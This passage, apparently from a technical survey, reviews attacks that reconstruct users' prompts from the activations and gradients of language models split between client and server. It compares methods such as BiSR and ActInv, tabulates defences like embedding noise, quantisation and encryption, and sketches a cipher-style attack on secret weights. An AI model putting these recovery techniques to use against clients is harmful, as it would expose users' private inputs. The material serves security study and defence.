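The comparison used a cut after five blocks, so it does not show that the simple search would work through 60 layers. Without its two improvements, Qu and colleagues' attack differs from the simple search mainly in its measure of distance, and it recovered only 38.5% at that depth. Recall also fell with depth in Fan and Wang's own tests, from 98.9% with two client blocks to 69.8% with seven, when half the activations were set to zero on the smallest Qwen3 model. The extra steps in the 2025 attack are probably worthwhile for deep cuts but unnecessary for shallow ones, which are the usual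 choice when the client has a weak machine.

Fan and Wang support their method with a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost always produce different activations. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify the prompt, but a search is not guaranteed to find it. The proof applies to sequences of real tokens, while the search moves through embeddings that may not correspond to any token.

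### Defences tested on text

Most of the defences tested on text add noise, which tends to damage the language model before it stops the attack. The table below shows that damage as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. For BiSR, the table gives the score of the best-performing version. Without a defence, the score was 95.8% for Llama 2, with a perplexity of about 15.

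| Defence | Attack and model | Text recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise on token embeddings | BiSR, Llama 2 | 91.1% | 32 |
| Strong noise on token embeddings | BiSR, Llama 2 | 72.3% | 139 |
| Mild noise on activations | BiSR, Llama 2 | 76.3% | 32 |
| Strong noise on activations | BiSR, Llama 2 | 56.4% | 269 |
| Weak decorrelation | BiSR, GPT-2 | 81.4% | 5 |
| Stronger decorrelation | BiSR, GPT-2 | 64.6% | 30 |
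| Noise on activations | Qu and colleagues, Llama-65B | 79.5% | 14 |

To resist noise, BiSR trains its decoder on text with several levels of noise, so the server copies the defence much as it does with images. Under strong embedding noise, this training raised the decoder's score from 28% to 52%. The server can also pass the noisy activations through a few of its own layers before decoding them, because those layers learn to remove some of the noise when they are fine-tuned under it.

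The third way is to use the gradient. The embedding noise effectively swaps some words for similar ones before the client's layers process them, but the labels still contain the original words, so the gradient still reveals them. A client that protects only its activations therefore remains vulnerable to this attack. The image attacks have no equivalent because an image's label does not contain the image.

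Luo and colleagues' first attacker failed when the client added noise to its token embeddings. Its accuracy on GPT-2 fell from over 94% at every tested layer to at most 7%. The noise also turned GPT-2's output into nonsense, such as the same word over and over. Chen and colleagues' models tolerated noise better, probably because they were trained with it.

Reducing the precision of the activations has a similar drawback. Qu and colleagues found that using eight bits per number barely affected their attack. Using four bits made the attack much less accurate but raised perplexity to 28. Fan and Wang propose choosing the direction of the noise, rather than drawing it at random, to mislead the search as much as possible while changing the server's output as little as possible. They report better protection than random noise with a small loss of accuracy. Their main tests use ActInv, and an attacker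 who can train a decoder on the protected activations may be harder to mislead.

Encryption avoids the trade-off with accuracy but is very slow. Luo and colleagues cite a system that takes about 14 minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, about 840 times longer than normal. They also suggest that a coordinator could shuffle prompts from several users before submitting them, so that an attacker cannot tell which activations belong to its own queries. Shuffling would delay replies and cannot work in systems like Petals, where participants submit prompts directly.

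### When the attacker has neither queries nor weights

An attacker who can query the model can collect training pairs for text or images that way instead of getting them from a shadow model. Text is easier to recover because there is a fixed list of possible answers, and the activations for each one cluster together. An attacker who knows the weights doesn't need a shadow model at all, because they can use the weights both to make training pairs and to search for the original input.

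The bigger difference between the two fields is that an attacker is more likely to know the client's approximate weights when the model is a language model. An image client in split learning typically starts from random weights that the server never sees. A language model is too expensive to train from scratch, so the client starts from weights that are public or that the server supplied. Fine-tuning seems to change those weights too little to stop the attack.

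Shadow models were designed for an attacker who has neither query access nor a close copy of the weights. None of these studies trained a shadow model on text by matching its activations to the client's, as SDAR and FORA do for images. The closest is the decoder that Chen and colleagues tested without public weights, but its results of 33% to 60% are hard to interpret if it kept the public embedding table.

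Secret weights might still protect text less than they protect images. If activations for the same token cluster together, the server can identify the clusters without knowing which token each one represents. It could count how often each cluster appears and which clusters follow one another, then compare these counts with ordinary text, much as a codebreaker solves a substitution cipher. This would require many prompts, and the clusters would have to stay well separated, which is most likely at a shallow cut.
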